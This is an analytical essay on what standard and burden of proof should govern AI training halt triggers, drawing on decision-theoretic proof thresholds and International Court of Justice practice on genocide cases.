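# Error costs and the standard of proof for halting AI training

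## What would a standard of proof decide in an AI halt agreement?

A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be about a disputed fact before acting on it. Common-law courts use three main standards. In most civil cases, the judge applies the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The party making a claim wins if the claim is more likely true than false, meaning its probability is above 50%. American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some weightier civil matters, such as confining a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges mostly decline to put numbers on these two higher standards, but legal writers often place clear and convincing evidence at about 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or higher.

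The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines who loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries this burden, so a jury that remains in doubt must acquit.

Both rules matter for a type of agreement that researchers have proposed since 2023, under which developers or governments would stop training an AI model that turned out to have a dangerous capability. Computers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A halt trigger is a condition in an agreement, law or company policy that requires a training run to stop once somebody decides the condition has been met. That decision is called a trigger finding. The evidence for it comes largely from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing.

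Suppose inspectors test a model halfway through training and estimate a 30% chance that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the inspectors must establish the capability on the balance of probabilities, training continues. If they need only reasonable suspicion, the low standard on which American police may briefly stop a person, training probably stops. If the developer must instead show that the model lacks the capability, the same test results put the chance of that at 70%. Training then continues if the standard is the balance of probabilities, but stops if it is clear and convincing evidence, taken here as 75%.

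### The four outcomes

A trigger finding can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one.

| | The model has the dangerous capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The run stops** | Justified halt | Needless halt (false positive) |
| **The run continues** | Missed capability (false negative) | Correct continuation |

Evaluations can produce either error. A 2024 primer on AI risk policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains that a model may do well on a test because it memorised similar problems during training, then fail at the real task. Halting that model would be needless. Another model may look harmless because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, then show the capability later when more skilled people use it.

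For a fixed body of evidence, raising the standard of proof means that fewer harmless training runs are stopped but more of the dangerous ones continue. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

A needless halt is also easier to undo than a missed capability. A developer that stopped a run needlessly can restart it, though it loses some time and money. A missed capability leaves behind a finished model, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining the use of a model that already exists. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the model across different chips and saves many checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model). A government that discovered the capability late would therefore have to monitor how the developer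 used its computers and watch for theft of the copies.

### Trigger clauses in existing proposals

The most detailed proposal for a halt agreement is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to prevent AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and recommended a less sweeping design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

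Two older schemes start with companies. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all developers of the most advanced models pause related work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Under the if-then commitments described in the Carnegie primer, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model acquires a certain capability, and to delay its work if they are not ready.

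| Proposal | Who decides | On what finding | With what consequence | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues | An international technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | The body can pause one run or a whole class of runs until it deems them safe | None stated |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes, which are government testing bodies | The institutes "determine" that a model poses unacceptable risk | States ensure that development pauses | None stated |
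| Coordinated pausing, by Alaga and Schuett | Developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | A model "fails a set of evaluations" | The developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and other developers follow | None stated |
| If-then commitments, in the Carnegie Endowment primer | The developer, later perhaps a regulator | A model has, or comes near, a "tripwire" capability | Protections must be in place; work waits if they are not | None stated, though the example sets a level of risk |

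The MIRI draft limits training in two quite different ways, one of which is a cap on computation. Article IV prohibits any run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Proving a breach means counting operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but wrote that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They also noted that numerical caps in treaties avoid disputes over what qualitative language means.

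The other limit, the power to pause a monitored run, rests on that sort of language. "Worrisome" describes what the monitors must find, and the only word about the strength of the evidence is "indicates". One official could read "indicates" as requiring a hint and another as requiring a demonstration. In the 30% case above, an order to pause and a refusal to pause would both fit the text. The drafters did attach a phrase about evidence to two other powers. Inspecting a suspected site requires "credible information" of dangerous activity, and using sabotage or military force against a project requires "credible evidence". Neither phrase corresponds to one of the three familiar legal levels, and it is odd that the wording for an inspection is almost the same as the wording for an attack.

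The draft has more detail on the burden of proof, although it never uses the term. A monitored run cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility both approve it in writing, so doubt or silence at that stage counts against the developer. Once the run is under way, the technical body has to point to something worrisome to pause it, so doubt favours continuing. After a pause, doubt counts against the developer again, because the run stays stopped until the body thinks it safe. An alternative version of the article, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same "worrisome" clause but treats a run as approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

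The United States and China are the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions, even when the paused run is its own. A written standard of proof would give the other government a criterion for judging a veto, though it would not remove the veto power.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty places the burden of proof on different parties in two consecutive sentences. The safety institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which requires the developer to prove safety. But the duty to pause arises when the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which requires the institutes to prove the risk. Neither sentence settles what happens when the institutes can't reach either conclusion, and many of the difficult cases would probably be like this. In an article for Time, the Existential Risk Observatory,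 the nonprofit behind the treaty, used looser wording. Signatories would halt "potentially unsafe" training once AI came too close to escaping human control, and the institutes would judge when that point had arrived. "Potentially unsafe" suggests a much lower standard than "determine".

Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views of who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms in other high-risk industries do. Righetti worries that current tests would persuade nobody. A model that does badly on a biology test is probably safe in that respect, but a good result doesn't prove that the model could help a non-expert build a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would settle the matter,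 such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model could build one. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they concede that this is not feasible in practice and fall back on broader risk assessments.

An agreement that assigns the burden of proof would still need to specify how much proof is required. According to the Carnegie primer, it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has a tripwire capability. Developers could therefore train nothing if they had to exclude the capability with certainty, but they could train a good deal if they only had to show that it was improbable.

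Coordinated pausing relies on a plain fact, whether a model failed a test, but there is still uncertainty in choosing the pass mark. How likely it is that a model with a failing score has the capability depends on how hard the test is and how closely it resembles the real task, so whoever designs the evaluations also sets the standard of proof, perhaps without noticing. Alaga and Schuett did not propose a pass mark, but they suggested that a model might have to pass a more demanding and more varied set of tests before work resumes. They also expected developers to hesitate before giving an auditor this power, especially one with discretion to make subjective judgments, because a pause could cost a company millions or billions of dollars. A stated standard would narrow that discretion, which may make companies more willing to accept the arrangement.

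The if-then example comes closest to giving a number. Its tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person, with a college education but no deep relevant expertise, so that the person has a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A note gives "greater than 10 percent" as an example of a substantial chance. That figure is a level of risk, and it doesn't specify how confident the evaluator must be that the risk is that high. An evaluator might think it 40% likely that a model gives a novice a better than 10% chance. A rule that fixed both figures would be a two-tier standard. The primer does allow a buffer, which requires the protections once tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. That works somewhat like a lower standard of proof, but nobody has said how wide the buffer should be.

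Company policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to halt because it applies only after a model has passed the company's "Critical" capability threshold. A model could therefore have the capability during development before anyone detects it. The developer must also specify its safeguards for such a model, but does not have to prove them sufficient. Anthropic's policy once required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. The company removed that commitment in version 3.0, released in February (Anthropic, 2026), as PC Gamer reported. AiNews reported that Anthropic had hoped predefined capability thresholds would give the whole industry clear points for joint action, but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. A later section covers what developers have actually paused on.

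In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes part of what a standard of proof would need. In the government-run project she outlines, a dedicated team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development, and the project could proceed to its next stage only on an affirmative case for safety. She also sets the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for pausing, which seems sensible because reporting is less burdensome. She does not specify the probability at which a run must stop.

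### Gravity and error costs

Anyone who tried to fill the gap could draw on two respected traditions, which lead to opposite standards. Courts tend to require more proof for graver matters. A criminal conviction requires more proof than a claim for an unpaid debt, and the International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence before it finds a state responsible for genocide. Few findings about an AI system could be graver than that it might help someone kill millions of people, so a drafter who followed the courts would require near certainty before halting a training run.

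In decision theory, the proof threshold is the probability above which halting has the better expected result. The worse a missed capability is compared with a needless halt, the lower that threshold. A drafter who followed this reasoning would stop the same run on fairly modest evidence. Alaga and Schuett wanted the trigger for a pause to be "very high" because a pause is so intrusive, but they also thought it crucial to avoid false negatives because the harm could be severe. They wrote that how to balance the two "is still an open question".

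## How do the costs of two errors set a threshold of proof?

The usual derivation of a proof threshold comes from work on criminal trials. Two American legal scholars, John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969, treated a verdict as a decision under uncertainty, like a bet or an investment. They worked independently, according to Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*. A jury can only estimate the probability of guilt, so they asked how high it must be for convicting to have a better expected result than acquitting. The same reasoning applies to an AI training run, with halting in place of convicting and a dangerous capability in place of guilt.

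The threshold depends on how bad each error is. Most writers start from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Cullerne Bown (2018) points out in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification* that the remark supports a warning about circumstantial evidence, which includes the advice never to convict anyone of murder until the body is found. Blackstone was not proposing a formula. Voltaire put the ratio at two to one, Benjamin Franklin at a hundred to one and, according to Teichman (2018), the medieval philosopher Maimonides at a thousand to one.

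### The two-error version

Call the probability of guilt P. Let D_i be the disutility, or cost, of convicting an innocent person, and D_g the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. Acquitting is a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected cost is P × D_g. Convicting is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, which has probability 1 − P, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × D_i. The jury should convict when acquitting has the higher expected cost:

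P × D_g > (1 − P) × D_i

Adding P × D_i to both sides gives P × (D_i + D_g) > D_i. Dividing by D_i + D_g leaves P alone on the left, and the right-hand side is the proof threshold:

p* = D_i / (D_i + D_g)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, D_i is 10 and D_g is 1, so p* is 10/11, or about 91%. The two expected costs are equal at that probability, because acquitting has a 10/11 chance of costing 1 and convicting has a 1/11 chance of costing 10. If acquitting a guilty person is instead ten times worse, p* falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, p* is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. Voltaire's ratio gives 67%, Franklin's 99% and Maimonides's 99.9%.

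Only the ratio of the two costs enters the formula. This is a problem for the common argument that criminal trials need a strict standard because so much is at stake. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, replies that high stakes also make false acquittals worse, and that multiplying both costs by the same factor doesn't change the balance. If each error in a murder trial were a hundred times as costly as the same error in a theft trial, the two trials would have the same threshold. The gravity of a charge raises the threshold only if it increases the cost of a false conviction by a larger factor than the cost of a false acquittal, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

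The costs can also be estimated from crime statistics. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, measured them in victims. He estimated that a serial offender who is falsely acquitted commits about 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would typically have spent in prison, so a false acquittal costs 1.2. A false conviction costs 2.2, which is 1 for the innocent person in prison plus about 1.2 for the crimes of the real culprit, who is still free. The threshold is then 2.2 / (2.2 + 1.2), or 65%. First-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, which cuts the cost of a false acquittal to 0.4 and raises the threshold to 85%. Laudan concluded that courts should use a lower standard of proof for serial offenders. His thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that wrongful imprisonment is as bad as one serious crime. If it were as bad as five, the threshold for serial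 offenders would be 84%.

### The four-outcome version

Trials also end in correct verdicts, and these have some value too. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, set out the model with all four outcomes, mainly in order to criticise it. (A later section covers his moral objections.) Each outcome has a utility, written U:

| | The defendant is guilty | The defendant is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Convict** | U_TP (true positive) | U_FP (false positive) |
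| **Acquit** | U_FN (false negative) | U_TN (true negative) |

The expected utility of a decision is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

Convicting: P × U_TP + (1 − P) × U_FP

Acquitting: P × U_FN + (1 − P) × U_TN

The jury should convict when the first sum is larger than the second. Moving the terms for a guilty defendant to the left and the terms for an innocent one to the right turns that condition into:

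P × (U_TP − U_FN) > (1 − P) × (U_TN − U_FP)

This has the same shape as the two-error inequality, so the same two steps solve it:

p* = (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TN − U_FP) + (U_TP − U_FN)]

*Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (Laudan and Saunders, 2009) uses the formula in this form, and *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) proves it line by line.

Each bracket compares two decisions about the same defendant. U_TN − U_FP is how much better it is to acquit an innocent person than to convict them, and U_TP − U_FN is how much better it is to convict a guilty person than to acquit them. Tribe noted that Kaplan's two disutilities correspond to these two differences. On that reading, the two-error formula is a shorter way of writing the four-outcome one, although several authors have criticised Kaplan for leaving out the correct verdicts. The formula gives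 the wrong threshold when somebody rates each error without comparing it with the correct verdict and uses those ratings as the disutilities.

A threshold exists only if both differences are positive. Kaplan considered a jury that would rather convict the defendant even if he were innocent of the crime charged, perhaps because of his past. That jury would convict at any probability of guilt. If the penalty were so harsh that the jury preferred to acquit even a guilty defendant, it would always acquit.

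Tribe also doubted that there is always a single threshold. A juror might regret a false conviction more if guilt had seemed only just probable enough than if it had seemed virtually certain. The utilities would then depend on P. If they change linearly with P, the condition for convicting becomes quadratic, and Tribe pointed out that a quadratic can have two solutions between 0 and 1. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this one has only one. Convicting is the worse choice when P is 0 and the better choice when P is 1, so the quadratic starts below zero and ends above it, which means it crosses zero exactly once.

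### Where the utilities come from

Tribe described a way to obtain the numbers. A juror assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, say convicting a guilty person, and 0 to the worst, say convicting an innocent one. The juror then compares a guaranteed correct acquittal with a gamble between those two outcomes. If the juror would be equally satisfied with a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst, the correct acquittal has a utility of 2/3. Suppose the same procedure gives a false acquittal a utility of 1/2. Then U_TN − U_FP is 2/3, U_TP − U_FN is 1/2, and p* is 4/7, or about 57%.

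Tribe accepted that many people would find 4/7 much too low for a criminal conviction. In a 1981 study that Jellema describes, Nagel, Lamm and Neef asked people how they valued the two kinds of error, and some of the answers implied a surprisingly low standard for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some respondents changed their answers when they learned this. Jellema thinks this approach is reasonable. If a threshold looks absurd, people can check whether the utilities left out some cost or benefit, and repeat this until the utilities and the threshold both seem acceptable. The method exposes the assumptions to criticism, but it also lets people adjust the utilities until they get the standard they already wanted.

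The legal scholar Erik Lillquist gave an example in 2002 that keeps Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio between the two errors. A correct acquittal is worth 0, a correct conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. For an innocent defendant, acquittal is better than conviction by 0 − (−10) = 10. For a guilty defendant, conviction is better than acquittal by 1 − (−1) = 2. The threshold p* is therefore 10/12, or 83%. Giving a correct conviction a modest value lowers the threshold by eight percentage points, although the utilities of the two errors are unchanged.

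Larger changes are easy to produce. In the table below, a false conviction is always −10 and a false acquittal always −1. The values for correct verdicts are invented, except those from Lillquist.

| Assumption about correct verdicts | True acquittal | True conviction | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has any value | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Lillquist's example | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| Convicting the guilty is very valuable | 0 | 7 | 56% |
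| Convicting the guilty is as good as convicting the innocent is bad | 0 | 10 | 48% |
| Acquitting the innocent is as good as convicting them is bad | 10 | 0 | 95% |

Laudan and Saunders collected proposals from legal scholars. All the proposals treated a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal and made reasonable assumptions about correct verdicts, yet the resulting thresholds ranged from 55% to 95%. A ten-to-one ratio is therefore compatible with a threshold close to the civil standard or with one higher than most people mean by proof beyond reasonable doubt. Laudan and Saunders also argued that some plausible assumptions would put the threshold below 50%.

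### Why the ratio between the errors is not enough

Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's utilities gives −10 for a true acquittal, −9 for a true conviction, −11 for a false acquittal and −20 for a false conviction. This preserves the order of the outcomes and the gaps between them. A true acquittal is still rated 10 above a false conviction, and a true conviction 2 above a false acquittal, so p* is still 83%. But the ratio of the false conviction's utility to the false acquittal's is now 20 to 11, or less than two to one. The two-error formula therefore gives 65% with these ratings and 91% with the original ones, although the preferences are the same.

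The reason is that utility has no natural zero. DeKay compares it to temperature on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, because in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68° and 50°. But if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Physicists found an absolute zero for temperature, but DeKay thought nobody was likely to find one for utility.

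Setting a threshold therefore requires comparing two differences: how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit them, and how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict them. Asking only how much worse one error is than the other does not work, because the answer changes with the choice of zero. Comparing the differences is harder than comparing the errors directly, and no familiar proverb expresses it.

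Blackstone's remark can also be read as a statement about a trade. Suppose that eleven defendants face identical evidence, and that ten of them are guilty. Acquitting all eleven produces ten false acquittals and one true one, while convicting them all produces ten true convictions and one false one. For anyone indifferent between these results, U_TN − U_FP must be ten times as large as U_TP − U_FN, so the four-outcome formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. On this reading, 91% is the right threshold for someone who holds Blackstone's view, because the trade already includes the value of the correct verdicts. With Lillquist's utilities, the court would instead be indifferent if five of six defendants were guilty.

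Many authors still prefer to count only the errors, which works under certain conditions. If the two correct outcomes are equally good, one can set both to zero and measure the errors from there. Cullerne Bown mentions another way: give each correct outcome the exact opposite value of the corresponding error. This doubles both differences, so the threshold stays the same.

Günther gives the most recent defence of the first condition. He argues that a judge should aim only to give people the punishment they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. A correct conviction and a correct acquittal both give defendants what they deserve, so neither has any cost. A false conviction costs more as the undeserved punishment gets longer, while the cost of a false acquittal stays fixed. Günther illustrates this with Dutch sentences, counting every three years of prison as one unit of cost. A 30-year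 sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, so the threshold is 91%. For shoplifting, which carries a maximum of four years and a fine, the threshold is about 57%.

Günther's account therefore supports requiring more proof for graver charges, because it excludes deterrence and the need to keep dangerous people off the streets. Those are the main reasons to think that wrongly acquitting a murderer is worse than wrongly acquitting a shoplifter. Laudan's calculation includes the crimes that freed offenders go on to commit, so greater danger lowers the threshold. Günther can defend the exclusion in a theory of punishment, but it would be much harder to defend for a rule meant to prevent harm, such as one for preventive detention, which a later section covers.

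### Why a threshold does not fix the number of errors

Many lawyers instead read Blackstone's ratio as a target for the courts' results, so that the standard of proof should be whatever produces about ten false acquittals for every false conviction. DeKay showed that the 91% threshold meant to achieve this can lead to any ratio of errors, including more false convictions than false acquittals. The ratio also depends on how well the evidence separates guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of the defendants are guilty.

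In a small example, three courts each try 1,000 defendants and convict only if the probability of guilt is above 91%. The evidence against each defendant is either strong or weak, and the judges know how often each kind occurs. In Court A, 800 defendants are guilty, and there is strong evidence against 97.5% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent. Court B also has 800 guilty defendants, but its investigators are less effective and find strong evidence against 50% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. Court C has the same rates of strong evidence as Court A, but only 400 of its defendants are guilty.

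| | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants with strong evidence against them | 780 | 400 | 390 |
| Innocent defendants with strong evidence against them | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Probability of guilt if the evidence is strong | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| Probability of guilt if the evidence is weak | 11% | 69% | 2% |
| False convictions | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| False acquittals | 20 | 400 | 400 |

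Courts A, B and C all apply the same threshold correctly, but with different results. Court A convicts two innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, the opposite of what Blackstone wanted. Court B acquits 20 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. Court C convicts nobody, because even its strong evidence leaves a 24% chance that the defendant is innocent.

Court A could reach the ten-to-one target by randomly acquitting about a third of the defendants it has strong evidence against. It would then make about 27 false convictions and 271 false acquittals. Suppose a false conviction costs 10 and a false acquittal costs 1, as the target was supposed to express, and correct verdicts cost nothing. Meeting the target this way would then raise the total cost of the court's errors from 420 to about 541.

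DeKay concluded that probabilistic thresholds are sound and that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors. Cullerne Bown, who wrote that nobody had refuted DeKay's argument, thinks the law still lacks an adequate quantitative basis for moving from a ratio of errors to a policy. He proposes evaluating courts by counting their correct and incorrect verdicts, without using probabilities. DeKay's proof doesn't require going that far. It shows that a threshold is a rule for deciding each case well given the evidence, and that the total number of errors also depends on other things.

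Changing the standard of proof does move the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions in a predictable direction, but where the ratio ends up depends on the court. In 1970, the US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who cited Kaplan, wrote in a concurring opinion that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. DeKay agreed, and defended Harlan against critics, including Tribe, who took him to mean that the criminal standard should guarantee more false acquittals than false convictions.

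For the same reason, counting errors is not enough to judge a standard of proof. Laudan blamed proof beyond reasonable doubt for a very large number of false acquittals in the United States. Dei Vecchi objects in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that even if the number were right, Laudan had not shown that the standard caused it. Courts A and C, for example, use the same standard but have 20 and 400 false acquittals.

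The share of guilty defendants, or base rate, also affects how much evidence it takes to reach a given threshold. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of guilt after hearing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The evidence must therefore satisfy:

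likelihood ratio > [p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − base rate) / base rate]

With a threshold of 90%, the first bracket is 9. If half of all defendants are guilty, the second bracket is 1, and the evidence must be more than 9 times as probable under guilt as under innocence. If only a tenth are guilty, the second bracket is also 9, and the required likelihood ratio is 81. Koppl calculated these ratios in *Comment on Laudan* (2018), along with those for a threshold of 70%, which are about 2.3 and 21.

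Koppl criticized Laudan's lower standard for serial offenders. A jury that knows about a defendant's record may consider him 80% likely to be guilty before it hears any other evidence. That is already above the 70% needed to convict, so the jury could convict on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 0.58, including some evidence that points towards innocence.

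## Why do international courts ask for more proof of graver charges?

The International Court of Justice is the United Nations court that decides legal disputes between states. Its statute sets no standard of proof, so the judges have worked one out case by case, requiring more certainty for graver accusations. The practice goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty people, and Britain alleged, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The judges held that such an exceptionally grave charge required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided.

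That reply became a general rule in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the first case in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice held that "charges of exceptional gravity" need evidence that is "fully conclusive". It found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims in July 1995, and it did not hold Serbia directly responsible. In 2015 the court applied the same standard to Croatia's case against Serbia, and Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the evidence there did not meet it at all.

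Judge Rosalyn Higgins gave the pattern its best-known wording in 2003, in a separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States. She wrote that there was general agreement that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be" in the evidence. She was partly complaining that the Court had told the parties little else about what proof would satisfy it.

A court can ask for stronger evidence without setting a higher standard of proof. When true accusations are rare, it needs stronger evidence to reach the same threshold, and Higgins's sentence could describe a court that takes this into account. But "fully conclusive" does set a higher standard, because it describes how sure the judges must be after weighing everything, including how rare genocide is.

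### Gravity for the accused and gravity for the victims

A wrong finding of genocide stigmatizes a government and, in many people's eyes, a whole nation. It can also make taxpayers pay reparations for something their state did not do. Wrongly refusing to find genocide leaves survivors without recognition or compensation, and gives other governments less reason to fear the Court. Both errors do more harm in a genocide case than in a dispute over a damaged ship, but the harm to the accused is a reason for a higher standard of proof, while the harm to victims is a reason for a lower one.

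As Kaplow pointed out, multiplying the harm from both kinds of error by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose that in the ship case a wrong finding does 3 units of harm and a wrong refusal does 1, which gives a threshold of 75%. If a wrong refusal in a genocide case does 10 units of harm, a wrong finding would have to do 190 to give a threshold of 95%. A judge who wants 95% must therefore believe that moving from ships to genocide makes a wrong finding about 63 times worse but a wrong refusal only ten times worse. Someone might hold that view, but they would have to argue for it.

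The International Court of Justice has not explained why it requires more proof of graver charges, according to Bills (2023) in *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity*. In the Bosnian and Croatian genocide cases, the judges stressed the seriousness of the allegations and the stigma of a finding against the accused state. To Bills, this suggests they gave more weight to the consequences for that state than to other interests in the proceedings. She warns that the strict standard could make the gravest obligations in international law hard to enforce.

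In her doctoral thesis, *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, Bills (2025) combined a quantitative review of the Court's practice with close studies of selected cases. She concluded that the main influence on how the Court handles evidence is its sensitivity to the interests of the states before it. The judges are restrained when a finding would threaten a state's sovereignty or reputation, and more pragmatic when the state has less at stake. In boundary disputes, for example, they choose the line that the evidence makes most plausible.

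The boundary cases also fit an account based on error costs. If the judges draw the line in the wrong place, one state loses land that the other gains, and the loss is about the same whichever state it is. Equally harmful errors give a threshold of 50%, which means choosing the more plausible line. The same account explains the "fully conclusive" standard only if wrongly finding against the accused harms them far more than wrongly clearing them harms the victims.

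A wide margin is defensible when a court assigns blame after the event. The killings have usually been over for years by the time the judges rule, and refusing to call them genocide does not cause them. The judgment cannot be appealed, and a party can have it revised only if a decisive new fact comes to light within ten years. The Court can also hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and governments might withdraw that acceptance if they thought its rulings reckless. A refusal also need not leave the victims with nothing. In 2007 the Court still found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

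This reasoning resembles Günther's theory of punishment, which takes account of undeserved blame but not future danger. The reasoning is weaker when a judgment also affects what happens next. If refugees are waiting to go home, or the same army still controls the area, wrongly rejecting a charge can lead to further harm.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. It was the first time the Court had found that a state had committed genocide, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

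According to the second part of Milanovic's *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges again required "fully conclusive" evidence and made the level of certainty depend on the seriousness of the allegation, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited them to reconsider. Milanovic considers this standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase the Court had avoided because it belongs to criminal trials.

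They also kept a strict rule for inferring intent. Governments rarely announce a plan to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer genocidal intent from what soldiers did, and they may do this only if it is the only reasonable inference from the conduct. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, because an army can mean both to drive people out and to destroy them as a group. All the judges accepted this, but they disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. According to an online guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation.

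So fifteen judges applied the same standard and rule of inference to the same evidence, and split nine to six. The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the Court's earlier wording while treating the evidence far more flexibly. In the first part of his post for EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic says this description is partly accurate, though he thinks the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole. One reason for flexibility is that the judges could rely on a criminal tribunal's judgments in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, but relied mainly on United Nations investigators for Myanmar. One group of investigators had used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". The Court treated the group's findings with some caution but did not discard them, because it considered the group's methods rigorous.

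This flexibility lets a court rule against a state whose officials nobody has tried, which it could never do if it accepted only the verdicts of criminal tribunals. But the parties can learn less from the written standard than it seems. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the Court's approach to evidence as "structurally designed" to make findings of genocide rare, yet six months later the Court made such a finding without changing the wording of its standard.

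The rule of inference would matter a great deal in a halt agreement. If inspectors could stop a run only when a dangerous capability was the one reasonable explanation of a test score, a developer could often answer that the model might have memorised similar problems. In many cases that explanation would be reasonable, even if the capability was much more likely.

### The duty to prevent genocide

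The Genocide Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide, and the 2007 judgment requires much less certainty for this duty. It arises as soon as a government learns, or should normally have learned, of a "serious risk" of genocide. The judges thought it would be absurd for the duty to begin only when the killing does, since its purpose is to prevent the killing. They said a state can breach this duty without having been certain that genocide was under way or about to begin, whereas an accomplice must know that it is.

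Serbia's leaders had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, and the judges concluded that these leaders must have been aware of the danger at Srebrenica. Serbia had not shown that it did anything to prevent the massacre. The Court still required "proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" to find a breach of the duty.

The judgment therefore contains a two-tier standard. Suppose that a "serious risk" means at least 20% and a "high level of certainty" means 90%, although the judges gave no figures. A government that sees a 25% risk of genocide must act, to protect the potential victims. To protect the state from undeserved blame, a court that later examines its failure to act must be 90% sure that the government knew, or should have known, of a risk of at least 20%. The court does not have to be 90% sure that genocide was coming.

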